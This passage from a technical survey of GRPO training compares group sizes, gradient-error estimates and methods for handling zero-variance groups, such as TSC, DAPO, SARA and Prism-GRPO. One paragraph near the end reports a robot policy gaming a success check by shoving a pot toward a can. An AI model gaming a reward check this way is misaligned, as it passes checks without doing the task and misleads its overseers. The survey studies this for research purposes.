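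Gong and colleagues tested the estimators at 19 checkpoints from seven tasks. They tried 30 pilot sizes, from 8 prompts with 4 answers each to 128 prompts with 128 answers each, and divided a budget of 512 rollouts using the group size estimated from each pilot. The pessimistic estimator had a lower average gradient error than both alternatives for 27 of the 30 pilot sizes. Subtracting the bias without a penalty did worst when the pilot had few prompts and few answers, but it did about as well as the pessimistic estimator when the pilot was large.

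### From gradient error to accuracy

The gains in final accuracy are less clear. The table gives the percentage test accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct after 200 updates on three synthetic tasks and 500 updates on GSM8K. Every update used 512 rollouts, and each figure is the mean of five runs with different random seeds.

| Group size | Equation solving | Base conversion | Decimal arithmetic | GSM8K |
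|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7 | 68.8 | 48.1 | 78.7 |
| 4 | 55.3 | 70.2 | 50.1 | 79.3 |
| 8 | 54.8 | 68.9 | 50.8 | 79.1 |
| 16 | 51.8 | 67.2 | 50.5 | 79.1 |
| 32 | 49.4 | 62.7 | 48.5 | 79.0 |
| 64 | 44.2 | 61.0 | 47.8 | 78.8 |
| Adaptive | 55.7 | 70.6 | 51.0 | 80.2 |

The best fixed group sizes were 4 for base conversion and 8 for decimal arithmetic, close to the calculated values of 3.6 and 6.3. On GSM8K, scores for the fixed sizes differ by less than a point, which is too close to confirm a best size of 18. Zhou and colleagues also found mostly insignificant differences between group sizes on GSM8K.

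Gradient error poorly predicts how much accuracy is lost by choosing a bad group size. By the formula, groups of 2 on GSM8K and groups of 16 on base conversion both have over 70% more error than the minimum. Yet accuracy was 0.7 points lower than with the best fixed size on GSM8K and 3.0 points lower on base conversion. The formula's constants come from a single stage of training, which may explain part of this discrepancy.

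The adaptive method beat the best fixed size on all four tasks, but only by 0.2 to 0.9 points, and results varied by about as much between seeds. It beat bad fixed sizes by much more, up to 11.5 points against groups of 64 on equation solving. The method is mainly useful for avoiding a bad size without first doing runs at several sizes.

The experiments with other models used one run per setting. Gong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 800 problems from the DAPO collection and tested it on ten mathematics benchmarks. The adaptive method averaged 45.1%, compared with 44.5% for groups of 64, the best fixed size. Groups of 32 averaged 41.4%, well below groups of 16 and 64. A smooth error curve with one minimum can't explain that dip, so chance differences between runs are probably larger than the adaptive method's lead. On programming, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that sampled eight answers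 per problem averaged 38.1% with the adaptive method and 37.6% with the best fixed size. When the model gave one answer per problem, choosing the most likely token at each step, the adaptive method scored 39.3% and groups of 32 scored 39.4%.

The pilots took 7% to 10% of the total training time. The adaptive and fixed-size runs had the same number of updates, so the adaptive runs took longer. A comparison at equal training time would have given the fixed-size runs more updates and might have removed some of the small gains.

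### What gradient error leaves out

The formula covers a single update with a given budget, so it doesn't show how to divide a total budget between larger updates and more updates. Li and colleagues kept the group size at eight and raised the number of prompts per update from 128 to 1,024, which should cut the gradient error to an eighth. Across this range, their model needed about 123,000 rollouts to reach 77% on AIME problems, which took 120 updates at 128 prompts each and 15 at 1,024. With 2,048 or more prompts per update, it needed 60% more rollouts.

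The equal totals depended on Li and colleagues raising the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. When they doubled the batch from 128 to 256 prompts without raising the learning rate, the model needed 67% more rollouts. A more accurate gradient is of limited use unless the trainer also takes larger steps.

The best group size may also depend on the total budget, although G* does not. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied the number of prompts, the group size and the number of updates. With a fixed number of rollouts per update, more prompts worked better when the total budget was small, and larger groups worked better when it was large. A change in c₃/c₁ during training could produce this pattern, but Gong and colleagues observed the opposite trend early in training. The best group size was larger for their initial model than for later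 checkpoints.

Another limitation is that every prompt gets the same number of answers. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) sampled eight answers to each of 37,970 mathematics problems from an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. For 51.4% of the problems, the answers were all correct or all incorrect.

Gradient noise is another reason to use groups of different sizes. For a given set of prompts, and ignoring the small c₃ term, the error is lowest when the number of answers to each prompt is proportional to the standard deviation of that prompt's gradient contributions. If all answers have gradients of similar length, this standard deviation is roughly proportional to √(p(1 − p)), so a prompt with p = 0.5 should get about 2.3 times as many answers as one with p = 0.05. To use this rule, the trainer would have to estimate p before generating the answers.

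Mean squared error also depends on the length of the gradient estimate. When noise dominates, halving every estimate lowers the error, even though doubling the learning rate would exactly undo the change. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) avoids this problem by separately measuring how closely the average estimate matches the direction of the true gradient and how large the noise is relative to the squared length of that average. For RLOO, these measurements rank group sizes in the same order as mean squared error, because its average estimate is the true gradient at every size. The rankings can differ for GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation changes the average update in a way that depends on G.

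Like the oracle result, the error formula covers only a simplified GRPO without that division. It also assumes plain gradient ascent, but most trainers use the Adam optimizer, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. The squared distance gives the most weight to the parameters with the largest gradients, and Adam shrinks the steps for those parameters. The group size with the smallest gradient error may therefore not give the most accurate step under Adam.

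## Training runs that vary the group size

Gradient error describes one update, so only training runs can show whether a larger group produces a better model. But changing the group size always changes something else too. Suppose a trainer makes 1,000 updates, each with 32 prompts and 16 answers per prompt. There are at least three ways to increase the group size to 64.

| What stays the same | Prompts per update | Answers per prompt | Updates | Total rollouts | Prompts used |
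|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting point) | 32 | 16 | 1,000 | 512,000 | 32,000 |
| Prompts and updates | 32 | 64 | 1,000 | 2,048,000 | 32,000 |
| Rollouts per update | 8 | 64 | 1,000 | 512,000 | 8,000 |
| Prompts per update and total rollouts | 32 | 64 | 250 | 512,000 | 8,000 |

Keeping the prompts and updates fixed gives the larger groups four times the computation, so we would expect them to perform better. Keeping the rollouts per update fixed compares larger groups with more prompts, which is the trade-off behind the formula for G*. The last option compares larger groups with more updates. Researchers have used all three, and their conclusions depend heavily on the choice.

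### The same number of rollouts per update

Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with groups of 4 to 128 rollouts, five times for each group size. They kept the total at 1,024 rollouts per update. Groups of 32 had the highest average accuracy at every checkpoint from 300 to 800 updates, although groups of 16 came very close at two of them.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH once for each combination of group size and budget. The table gives the final test accuracy in percent.

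| Rollouts per update | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 | G = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.8 | 74.9 | 77.5 | 76.3 | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| 2,048 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 76.7 |
| 4,096 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 77.6 |

The best group size was 64 at the two smaller budgets and 128 at the largest. This seems to conflict with the claim by Zhou and colleagues that the optimum is "universal", meaning it depends on the data and the model but not on the budget or the number of updates. They suspect the shift to 128 occurs because the training set is finite, which their theory does not account for.

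The results are too noisy to confirm or refute the claim. At the largest budget, all six scores are within 0.9 points of one another, and groups of 8 came second. At the smallest budget, groups of 8 scored about two points or more below both groups of 4 and groups of 16, so the scores don't follow a smooth curve with a single peak. Quadrupling the rollouts per update should cut the gradient error to a quarter, but it raised the average accuracy across group sizes by only 0.2 points. By the earlier calculation, groups of 4 have just 19% more gradient error on GSM8K than the best size. If accuracy responds this weakly to gradient error, single runs are unlikely to find the best group size.

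The finite training set also can't explain the shift through the gradient error of a single update, because drawing prompts without repeats from a set of m lowers that error by c₁/m whatever the group size. The explanation would have to involve repetition over the whole run. With 4,096 rollouts per update, a run with groups of 4 uses 1,024 prompts per update and covers the roughly 7,500 training problems in MATH in about seven updates. A run with groups of 128 takes more than 230 updates, so each problem comes up far less often.

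### Scarce prompts or scarce computation

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on mathematics with groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 answers and compared the group sizes in two ways.

For the same number of distinct prompts, groups of 32 had the lowest error rate on held-out problems, but they used eight times as many rollouts as groups of 4. For the same amount of computation, small groups did better when that amount was low, and large groups did better when it was high. Groups of 32 therefore suit someone with few good problems and plenty of computation, while smaller groups suit a short run.

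Cheng and colleagues found the same dependence on computation over a much wider range. They spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on experiments with group sizes from 8 to 2,048. Most of the experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and two sets of mathematics problems. Before training, the model solved the 6,000 easy problems 30% to 60% of the time and the 5,000 hard ones at most 6.25% of the time.

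With 32 prompts per update, runs with small groups improved quickly and then leveled off, while runs with larger groups started more slowly but kept improving. The best group size therefore rose with the total number of rollouts. On the easy problems, it stopped rising at 512, and groups of 2,048 brought no further gain. On the hard problems, it stopped rising at a smaller size, and groups of 512 ended with lower accuracy than smaller groups.

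Cheng and colleagues explain why smaller groups can work better on hard problems, even though more attempts make a success more likely. In their account, very large groups use most of their rollouts on problems that the model almost never solves, while smaller groups allow more updates on the problems it has begun to solve.

None of this contradicts a fixed G*, because the number of rollouts per update grew along with the group. But in the test mentioned earlier, Cheng and colleagues held that number fixed and still found that longer runs on the easy problems favored larger groups. With 8,192 rollouts per update, groups of 8 cover 1,024 problems and finish the easy set in six updates, while groups of 512 cover 16 problems and need 375 updates. Smaller groups therefore repeat each problem many more times in a long run, and Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the advantage of large groups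 to overfitting when each update covers many problems.

The measurements also suggest that something other than gradient error is involved. On the easy problems, validation accuracy varied by 9.2% across group sizes but by only 1.9% across numbers of prompts per update. The two changes should have had similar effects, because by the error formula with the GSM8K constants, starting from groups of 8, eight times as many prompts would cut the error by a factor of 8 and eight times as many answers per prompt would cut it by a factor of 7.6. On the hard problems the effects were similar, with accuracy varying by 2.2% across group sizes and 3.1% across numbers of prompts, and the best group size no longer rose steadily with the length of the run.

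Cheng and colleagues propose a second mechanism, interference, in which an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. They compared groups of 8 and 128 after the same amount of computation. With groups of 8, the model mastered some easy problems but almost never solved others, although it had started with a success rate of at least 30% on all of them. With groups of 128, the model improved more evenly across problems.

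So the best group size probably depends on the length of the run when the trainer reuses a limited set of problems. G* can still be the size that minimizes the error of each update, because its derivation doesn't account for overfitting or interference.

### Groups of two

*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest challenge to large groups. It compares groups of 2 with groups of 16 on three models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Each run went through about 7,500 mathematics problems ten times, with 512 rollouts per update, so it used about 150,000 rollouts in total with groups of 2 and about 1.2 million with groups of 16.

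Wu and colleagues report that groups of 2 kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with 12.5% of the rollouts and 21% of the training time. The 98.1% includes problems the models could already solve before training. Across five combinations of model and training set, each tested on five benchmarks, the accuracies they list average 22.4% before training, 38.3% after training with groups of 2 and 39.4% with groups of 16. By this calculation, groups of 2 achieved about 94% of the improvement seen with groups of 16, which is still a lot for an eighth of the rollouts.

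The small groups may not have caused this saving, because the learning rate also differed between the runs. The run with groups of 2 made an eighth as many updates, so Wu and colleagues raised its learning rate eightfold, from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁶. With the Adam optimizer, the size of a step depends mainly on the learning rate, so both runs could move the parameters about equally far. Groups of 16 at the higher learning rate might also have reached nearly the same accuracy with far fewer rollouts. The paper doesn't include that run, or a comparison with groups of 16 after their first 150,000 rollouts at a suitable learning rate.

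Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why two answers can be enough. They compare GRPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers where people have marked one as better. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. GRPO does the same when a group of two has one right and one wrong answer. On this view, the group exists to supply contrasting answers, and an accurate estimate of p is unnecessary.

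GRPO's update resembles DPO's, but DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order, whereas GRPO gives every mixed pair the same weight. DPO also usually learns from a fixed set of pairs, while GRPO generates new answers as the model changes. More importantly, GRPO's update can be written in terms of pairs for groups of any size. The pairwise form explains why groups of 2 work, but it is not a reason to prefer them to groups of 8 or 16, which provide more pairs and less noise.

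A progress report from Tencent by Song, Lu and Liang gives the comparison some empirical support. They computed the gradients of different answers to the same question and found two clusters, which they liken to the two sides of a preference pair. However, these were the gradients PPO or GRPO would apply, so they included the advantage. In GRPO, right and wrong answers have advantages of opposite sign, which accounts for part of the separation.

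A common worry about groups of 2 is that the model will rarely find a correct answer to a hard question. Wu and colleagues point out that eight separate groups of 2 are as likely to include a correct answer as one group of 16, and more likely if the model improves in between. This is true, but their main experiment did not give both group sizes the same number of rollouts. Over ten passes, the model had 20 attempts at each problem with groups of 2 and 160 with groups of 16. If the success rate stayed at 1%, the chance of at least one success would be 18% with 20 attempts and 80% with 160.

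Training with groups of 2 had an inconsistent effect on how many problems the models could solve at all. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, it lowered the share of AIME 2025 problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 56.4% to 46.8%. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on MATH, it raised that share from 34.2% to 38.9%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the differences are about three problems for the first model and one or two for the second.

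### Hundreds of answers per prompt

At the other extreme, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used groups of 512 in *BroRL*. They started from ProRLv2, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had stopped improving after 3,000 updates with groups of 16. They continued training it on the same hardware in two separate runs, one with the original setting of 512 prompts and 16 answers per prompt, and the other with 128 prompts and 512 answers per prompt.

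| | Hours | Updates | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| Groups of 16 | 133.8 | 535 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| Groups of 512 | 122.8 | 134 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |

The larger groups did better on all three sets of tests in less time, with a quarter as many updates. After about 140 hours, they led by 0.33 percentage points across more than 10,000 test problems. Liu, Lu and colleagues found this lead highly significant in a paired test, but that test compares results problem by problem and doesn't account for how the gap could change if both runs were repeated.

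It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the larger groups, because each update also used 65,536 rollouts instead of 8,192 and a learning rate √8 times as high. No run had 16 answers to each of 4,096 prompts, which would have matched the 65,536 rollouts per update, so the effect of larger groups can't be separated from that of larger batches. Liu, Lu and colleagues also tested no group sizes between 16 and 512, so even a clear win for 512 wouldn't show whether 64 would have done as well.

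Part of the gain came from faster generation and fewer discarded groups. The hardware generated 72.4 answers per second with groups of 512 and 36.5 with groups of 16, because larger batches keep the processors busier and the hardware can process a prompt once for all of its answers. Groups of 512 were also less likely to have identical rewards throughout, so the trainer discarded fewer of them. Based on the number of updates and rollouts per update, the run with groups of 512 trained on about 8.8 million usable answers in 123 hours, while the run with groups of 16 trained on 4.4 million in 134 hours. This is an advantage for anyone with similar hardware, but a comparison at equal numbers of rollouts would not show it.

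*BroRL* argues that an update can make correct answers less likely when they don't appear in the group. Larger groups leave out fewer answers, and the paper proves that this reduces the effect in a simplified model where each answer is a single token. A simulation with between 4 and 51,200 samples per update showed the same effect. However, every run had 1,000 updates, so the largest used 12,800 times as many samples as the smallest. The simulation therefore shows that more samples per update help, but not whether the improvement justifies the extra computation.

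### The group sizes that laboratories publish

Published group sizes range from 16 answers per question in R1-Zero and ProRLv2 to 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. Although R1-Zero and ProRLv2 use the same group size, they differ by a factor of 16 in the number of prompts per update.

A published group size worked in that training run but may not have been the best choice. Answer length may matter more than gradient error when choosing a group size. In *DeepSeekMath*, the answers to one question totaled at most about 66,000 tokens. R1-Zero's much longer answers could total about 524,000 tokens even under its initial length limit, and groups of 64 would have raised that maximum fourfold. Hardware also affects the choice, as the doubled generation speed in *BroRL* shows.

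On problems like those in GSM8K and DAPO-Math-17k, the error curve is nearly flat for group sizes from 8 to 32, so a laboratory that picked 16 without testing might never notice a loss and would have little reason to search further. Settings can also persist because later experiments start from them. The version with groups of 16 in *It Takes Two* used 32 prompts per update, as R1-Zero did.

### Learning rates, models and measures of success

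The learning rate can determine which group size performs best. If the number of prompts stays fixed, a larger group gives a less noisy update, which usually allows a larger step. Tan and colleagues used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ throughout, which may have put their larger groups at a disadvantage. Cheng and colleagues tuned the learning rate at 1,024 rollouts per update, then tested three rules for setting it at 8,192. Raising it in proportion to the square root of the number of rollouts worked best. Leaving it unchanged slowed learning, and raising it in direct proportion to the number of rollouts made training unstable.

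The square-root rule sets the learning rate based on the total number of rollouts per update. Every update in *It Takes Two* used 512 rollouts, so this rule would have given both versions the same learning rate. Wu and colleagues instead used a rule based on the number of prompts, which made the two rates differ by a factor of eight. Neither rule is certain to give each group size its best learning rate. A fair comparison would tune the rate separately for each size, which would take considerable compute.

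The broad sweeps were also limited to models of at most 8 billion parameters, and nearly all of the sweeps trained on mathematics. The experiment by Li and colleagues with a 30-billion-parameter model compared only groups of 8 and 16. Outside text-only mathematics, Wu and colleagues found similar training curves for groups of 2 and 16 on programming and on geometry problems with diagrams. When Cheng and colleagues repeated part of their study with a Qwen3 model and a Llama model, larger groups again beat groups of 8 at high budgets. But on easy problems, validation accuracy leveled off or fell with groups of 128, although groups of 512 had worked best for the first model. Koyluoglu found that the best combination of prompts and answers also depends on how the trainer selects prompts.

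Even for a single model and training set, the best group size depends on how success is defined. Cheng and colleagues measured how often at least one of four answers was right and how often all four were. On the easy problems, the best group size was larger for getting all four right than for getting at least one right, while on the hard problems it was smaller. For problems that the original model had failed 128 times in a row, larger groups increased the share solved at least once in four attempts, but groups of 64 were best for getting all four answers right.

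## Groups whose answers all earn the same reward

A zero-variance group takes as much compute to generate as any other group but adds nothing to the update. Trainers can try to avoid such groups before training, before or during generation, or after grading. Some methods are instead designed to get a training signal from them.

### How often it happens

The model generates each answer separately, so for a prompt with success rate p, all G answers are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a zero-variance group is therefore

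p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 24.8% | 5.8% | 0.3% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 92.2% | 85.1% | 72.4% | 52.4% | 27.4% |
| 0.001 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 93.8% |

The row for 0.1 also applies to a success rate of 0.9, because swapping successes and failures doesn't change the chance that all answers earn the same reward. On a hard prompt with success rate p, a group needs about 0.7/p answers to have an even chance of containing at least one success, which is 35 answers at p = 0.02 and about 700 at p = 0.001.

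Training sets often contain many prompts that the model almost always fails and many that it almost always solves. The untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model that Koyluoglu tested failed all eight attempts at 34.3% of its mathematics problems and solved 17.1% on every attempt. When the trainer picked prompts at random, the share of zero-variance groups during training was 62% with 4 answers per group, 48% with 8, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32. Each doubling of the group size cut this share by only about a fifth. If every prompt had a success rate of 0.1, going from 8 to 16 answers would have cut it by more than half.

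The share of groups with mixed rewards exaggerates the benefit of larger groups, which also use more rollouts. *Prism-GRPO* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the average number of rollouts needed to get one mixed group from a prompt as G/(1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G). At a success rate of p = 0.02, that is 51 rollouts with groups of 2, 54 with groups of 8 and 67 with groups of 32, because a larger group mostly adds failures alongside each rare success.

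### Discarding the group and sampling another

DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, filters out zero-variance groups after grading. Its method, dynamic sampling, generates answers for more prompts than the update needs and repeats until the batch is full of mixed groups. The dropped groups still take compute to generate, so if half of all groups have zero variance, filling a batch takes twice as many rollouts as it would without filtering.

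Dynamic sampling drops zero-variance groups. With randomly chosen prompts and RLOO's advantages, this makes the average update larger without changing its direction. The method is therefore much like using a larger batch whose size varies to keep the number of mixed groups constant.

### Predicting which prompts will give mixed groups

Koyluoglu's method, the Thompson-sampled curriculum (TSC), chooses prompts before the model answers them. It first has the untrained model answer every prompt eight times and sorts the prompts into nine bins by number of correct answers, from zero to eight. For each bin, it keeps an estimate of the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, along with the uncertainty of that estimate.

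To fill a place in the batch, TSC draws a random number for each bin from a bell curve centered on the bin's estimate, with a width that reflects the uncertainty. It then takes a random prompt from the bin with the highest draw. After grading, it moves the estimates of the bins it used toward the observed standard deviations. It makes the estimates of the other bins less certain so that it will eventually sample from them again. TSC needs the bins because an average prompt came up at most 0.21 times in a training run, too seldom to track each one separately.

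Koyluoglu compared TSC with random selection in 168 runs of 250 updates. The runs covered ten combinations of prompts and answers per update, with at least three learning rates for each method and two random seeds per setting. The untrained model got 37.5% of attempts right on 500 held-out problems. The best setting reached 41.6% with random selection and 42.9% with TSC, so the gain from training was about a third larger with TSC.

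The average difference over all ten combinations was smaller, 0.64 points. TSC did better in seven, and the three where it did worse all used only four prompts per update. Koyluoglu estimates that a difference between two-run averages must exceed about 1.6 points to be distinguishable from chance, and only two combinations had a difference that large.

The two methods also favored different group sizes. These are the accuracies with 128 rollouts per update:

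| Prompts × answers | Random selection | TSC | Zero-variance groups TSC removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 4 | 40.87% | 42.94% | 56.5% |
| 16 × 8 | 41.43% | 42.30% | 80.3% |
| 8 × 16 | 41.45% | 42.25% | 84.7% |
| 4 × 32 | 41.59% | 42.53% | 95.5% |

When prompts are selected at random, only a larger group can make mixed rewards more likely. TSC mostly picks prompts that the model solves about half the time, and a group of four answers to such a prompt has mixed rewards 87.5% of the time. TSC can therefore use smaller groups and cover more prompts.

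Across the ten combinations in the table, removing more zero-variance groups did not bring a larger gain; the correlation was about zero. How much the difficulty varied within each update predicted the gain better. But when Koyluoglu directly increased that variation in one of the weak combinations, accuracy rose by 0.9 points instead of the predicted 2.0, so variation in difficulty is probably not the whole cause.

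The size of the gain depends on the setup. With eight prompts and eight answers per update, doubling the rank of the LoRA adapter cut the gain from 2.0 points to 0.5. A 4-billion-parameter model with 64 prompts per update finished at 57.6% with either method, even though TSC reduced the share of zero-variance groups from 54% to 14%. TSC may therefore help most when batches are small.

On programming problems, where a program had to pass every test, 68% of the untrained model's groups had zero variance. Training raised accuracy from 66.1% to 70.6% with random selection and to 71.9% with TSC. TSC matched random selection's best result with 63% as many rollouts. On two outside programming benchmarks, TSC did slightly better than random selection on one and slightly worse on the other.

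In the third task, a 30-billion-parameter agent researched financial questions and wrote reports. A language model scored each report by the share of criteria it met, and because of this partial credit only 1.1% of groups had zero variance. TSC scored 62.8% after 1,280 rollouts, close to the 63.2% that random selection reached after 2,816. Avoiding zero-variance groups can't explain why TSC needed fewer rollouts, because there were so few of these groups. Each method had only one run, and training TSC for longer didn't improve its score.

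### The cost of acting early or late

Koyluoglu also compared several remedies using eight prompts and eight answers per update:

| When the trainer acts | Method | Accuracy | Zero-variance groups in updates | Rollouts during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Random selection | 40.2% | 46% | 16,000 |
| Before training | Drop prompts solved 0 or 8 times out of 8 | 41.2% | 18% | 16,000 |
| Before training | Fixed weights that favor hard prompts with some successes | 41.6% | 19% | 16,000 |
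| Before generation | TSC | 42.3% | 11% | 16,000 |
| After grading | DAPO | 42.5% | 0% | 34,280 |

DAPO needed 2.1 times as many rollouts as TSC for about the same accuracy. But these counts exclude the initial pass over the training set, which all three methods that act before generation require. That pass took 303,760 rollouts, 19 times as many as the training run. For a single run of this size, DAPO therefore uses far fewer rollouts in total. The pass saves rollouts overall if many runs share its results, as Koyluoglu's did, or if one run generates millions of rollouts.

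DAPO's lead over random selection in the table also comes partly from its extra rollouts. With 16 random prompts per update instead of 8, GRPO scored 41.4% after 32,000 rollouts. DAPO's remaining lead of 1.1 points is small enough to be due to chance, which is consistent with dynamic sampling acting mainly like a larger batch.

GRESO, a method by Zheng and colleagues, makes its predictions without an initial pass. The more times in a row a prompt has produced a zero-variance group, the more likely GRESO is to skip it. In *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared GRESO with DAPO on three models and two training sets. GRESO used 1.5 to 3.4 times fewer rollouts, and its average accuracy was within 0.7 points of DAPO's in every comparison. But it relies on repeated results from the same prompts, so it would have little data to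 use in runs as short as Koyluoglu's.

### Deciding while the group is incomplete

A trainer can also generate part of a group and then decide whether to continue. Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets*, do this with a method called SARA. In their main setting, each update needs 64 mixed groups of eight, and the trainer proceeds as follows:

1. It generates two answers to each of 64 prompts and grades them.
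2. If a prompt has both a right and a wrong answer, the trainer keeps it, because no later answer can make the group uniform again.
3. If all of a prompt's answers so far have the same reward, the trainer calculates the chance that a full group of eight would be mixed.
4. If that chance is below 45%, it abandons the prompt and starts a new one. Otherwise, it generates one more answer and checks again.
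5. It continues until it has 64 mixed groups or reaches a spending limit.

The calculation in step 3 treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance that m answers in a row all fail is then 1/(m + 1). After n failures, the chance that all eight answers fail is (n + 1)/9, so the chance of a mixed group is (8 − n)/9. This is 67% after two failures, 56% after three and 44% after four. The trainer therefore stops sampling after four identical results, so a prompt that the model can't solve uses four rollouts instead of eight.

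Nomand and colleagues report that, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SARA used 22% fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling and reached an average accuracy of 53.3%, compared with 54.0% for dynamic sampling. A method that predicts difficulty from past results reached 53.1% with less than a third of SARA's rollouts. Combining the two gave 54.9% with 67% fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling, so most of that saving seems to come from prediction. The accuracy figures need some caution because the paper lists the same gains with four different training algorithms, 3.3 points on one number puzzle and 4.6 on a harder version, and noisy training runs would be expected to vary more.

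AdaRoll-GRPO does nearly the opposite and samples more answers for prompts whose rewards are still identical. Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, illustrate it with four questions and a budget of 16 answers. Two questions have mixed rewards after two answers each, so the other two receive five and seven answers instead of the four they would get in an even split. The method uses a policy computed before training to choose the next question based on the numbers of right and wrong answers so far. The policy maximizes a chosen measure of the finished batch, such as the smallest reward variance of any question in it.

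The two methods differ because SARA is designed to collect mixed groups efficiently, while AdaRoll-GRPO is designed to get a contribution from every question. The rule for minimizing gradient error gives each prompt answers in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), so it is closer to SARA in giving very hard prompts fewer answers. Extra answers can help with a prompt at p = 0.1, which needs ten attempts per success on average, but they are of little use at p = 0.001.

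Agents that act in many steps allow a different kind of early stopping. Zhai and Wang (2026), in *Selective Rollout*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with eight attempts per task of up to 30 actions each. After ten actions, their trainer counts the edits needed to turn each attempt's list of actions into each of the others. If the lists are nearly the same, it stops all eight attempts and leaves the group out of the update.

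Of 100 test groups, 39 had zero variance. This rule stopped 21 groups, 17 of which had zero variance. It saved 14% of the generation work, while a perfect prediction at the same point would have saved 26%. All four wrongly stopped groups involved attempts that began by searching drawers in the same order. In full training runs with four random seeds, the rule cut training time by 10.7% and raised success on 50 unseen tasks by 2.5 percentage points, or about one task.

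Zhai and Wang attribute the higher success rate to a larger gradient. Their trainer averages the update over all attempts, so attempts with zero advantage make it smaller. Leaving some of them out made the gradient 1.16 times as long. A higher learning rate would have had much the same effect, so this part of the benefit may not require stopping any groups early.

### Using the groups instead of avoiding them

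All-right and all-wrong groups can still contribute if something other than the outcome distinguishes the answers. Deng and colleagues use this idea to train robots, for which each attempt is expensive. Their method, Prism-GRPO, gives each attempt the reward

success + 0.2 × quality,

where success is 0 or 1 and quality runs from 0 to 1. Quality is lower the harder the robot bumps into objects it shouldn't touch. A failed attempt can earn at most 0.2 and a successful one earns at least 1, so quality never ranks a failure above a success. Prism-GRPO uses RLOO's advantages because GRPO's division by the standard deviation would enlarge small quality differences.

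In four simulated tasks with groups of 8, Prism-GRPO matched the best success rate of ordinary GRPO with 22% to 56% fewer rollouts. The reduction was largest in the pot-lifting task, where ordinary GRPO discarded 70% of its rollouts at the start of training. With the number of rollouts per update fixed, the improvement was smaller for groups of 16 and almost disappeared for groups of 32. This fits the formula, which at p = 0.1 gives a 43% chance of a zero-variance group for groups of 8 and a 3% chance for groups of 32.

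The extra score has to be related to success. When Deng and colleagues replaced the quality scores with random numbers, success sometimes improved early, but the gains were unstable. With the real scores, successful attempts were cleaner than failed ones in at least 89% of the scenes that had both outcomes.

The quality score also discouraged a form of cheating. In one task, the robot had to put a can beside a pot, but the success check used only their final positions, so the robot could pass by shoving the pot toward the can. Across training runs, this happened in 0.7% to 7% of cases with ordinary GRPO and in up to 20% with RL-ZVP, which fills zero-variance groups with advantages based on the model's own uncertainty. With Prism-GRPO, it happened in at most 1.3% of cases.

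Unlike collisions, the quality of a mathematical argument is not easy to measure. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that other fields may need an indirect measure or a separate model to judge quality, which would bring back the risk that led DeepSeek to avoid neural reward models for reasoning.

### Which prompts the model ends up learning from

Selecting prompts changes what the model trains on. Prompts that the untrained model had always failed or always solved made up 51% of the training set but only 0.3% of TSC's picks in the eight-by-eight runs. TSC does not correct for this change. Dividing each prompt's update by its chance of selection would restore the original average, but it would also give enormous weights to the few rarely chosen prompts.

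SARA shifts the balance between prompts less visibly. At p = 0.5, stopping after four identical results lowers the share of mixed groups from 99% to 87.5%. At p = 0.1, the share falls from 57% to 34%, so hard prompts lose more of their influence. With 0/1 rewards, a rule based only on the rewards changes how much each prompt counts but not the direction of its average update. Zhai and Wang's rule is based on the actions, so it could change the direction too.

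One reply is that the skipped prompts rarely produced a gradient anyway. Results on held-out problems, which came from the same collection and weren't selected by difficulty, support this. When Koyluoglu divided these problems into thirds by difficulty, TSC's average advantage over random selection was 0.3 points on the easiest third, 1.0 on the middle third and 0.6 on the hardest. These differences are small, but none suggests that the model got worse at the kinds of problems TSC skipped.

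However, TSC did not help the model solve more problems. With TSC, the model got 15.1% of problems right in all 16 attempts and 75.0% right at least once, compared with 14.2% and 75.5% with random selection. With either method, it solved about 36 problems it had never solved before training. Two runs with identical settings differed by about 32 such problems, so much of that apparent progress is chance.

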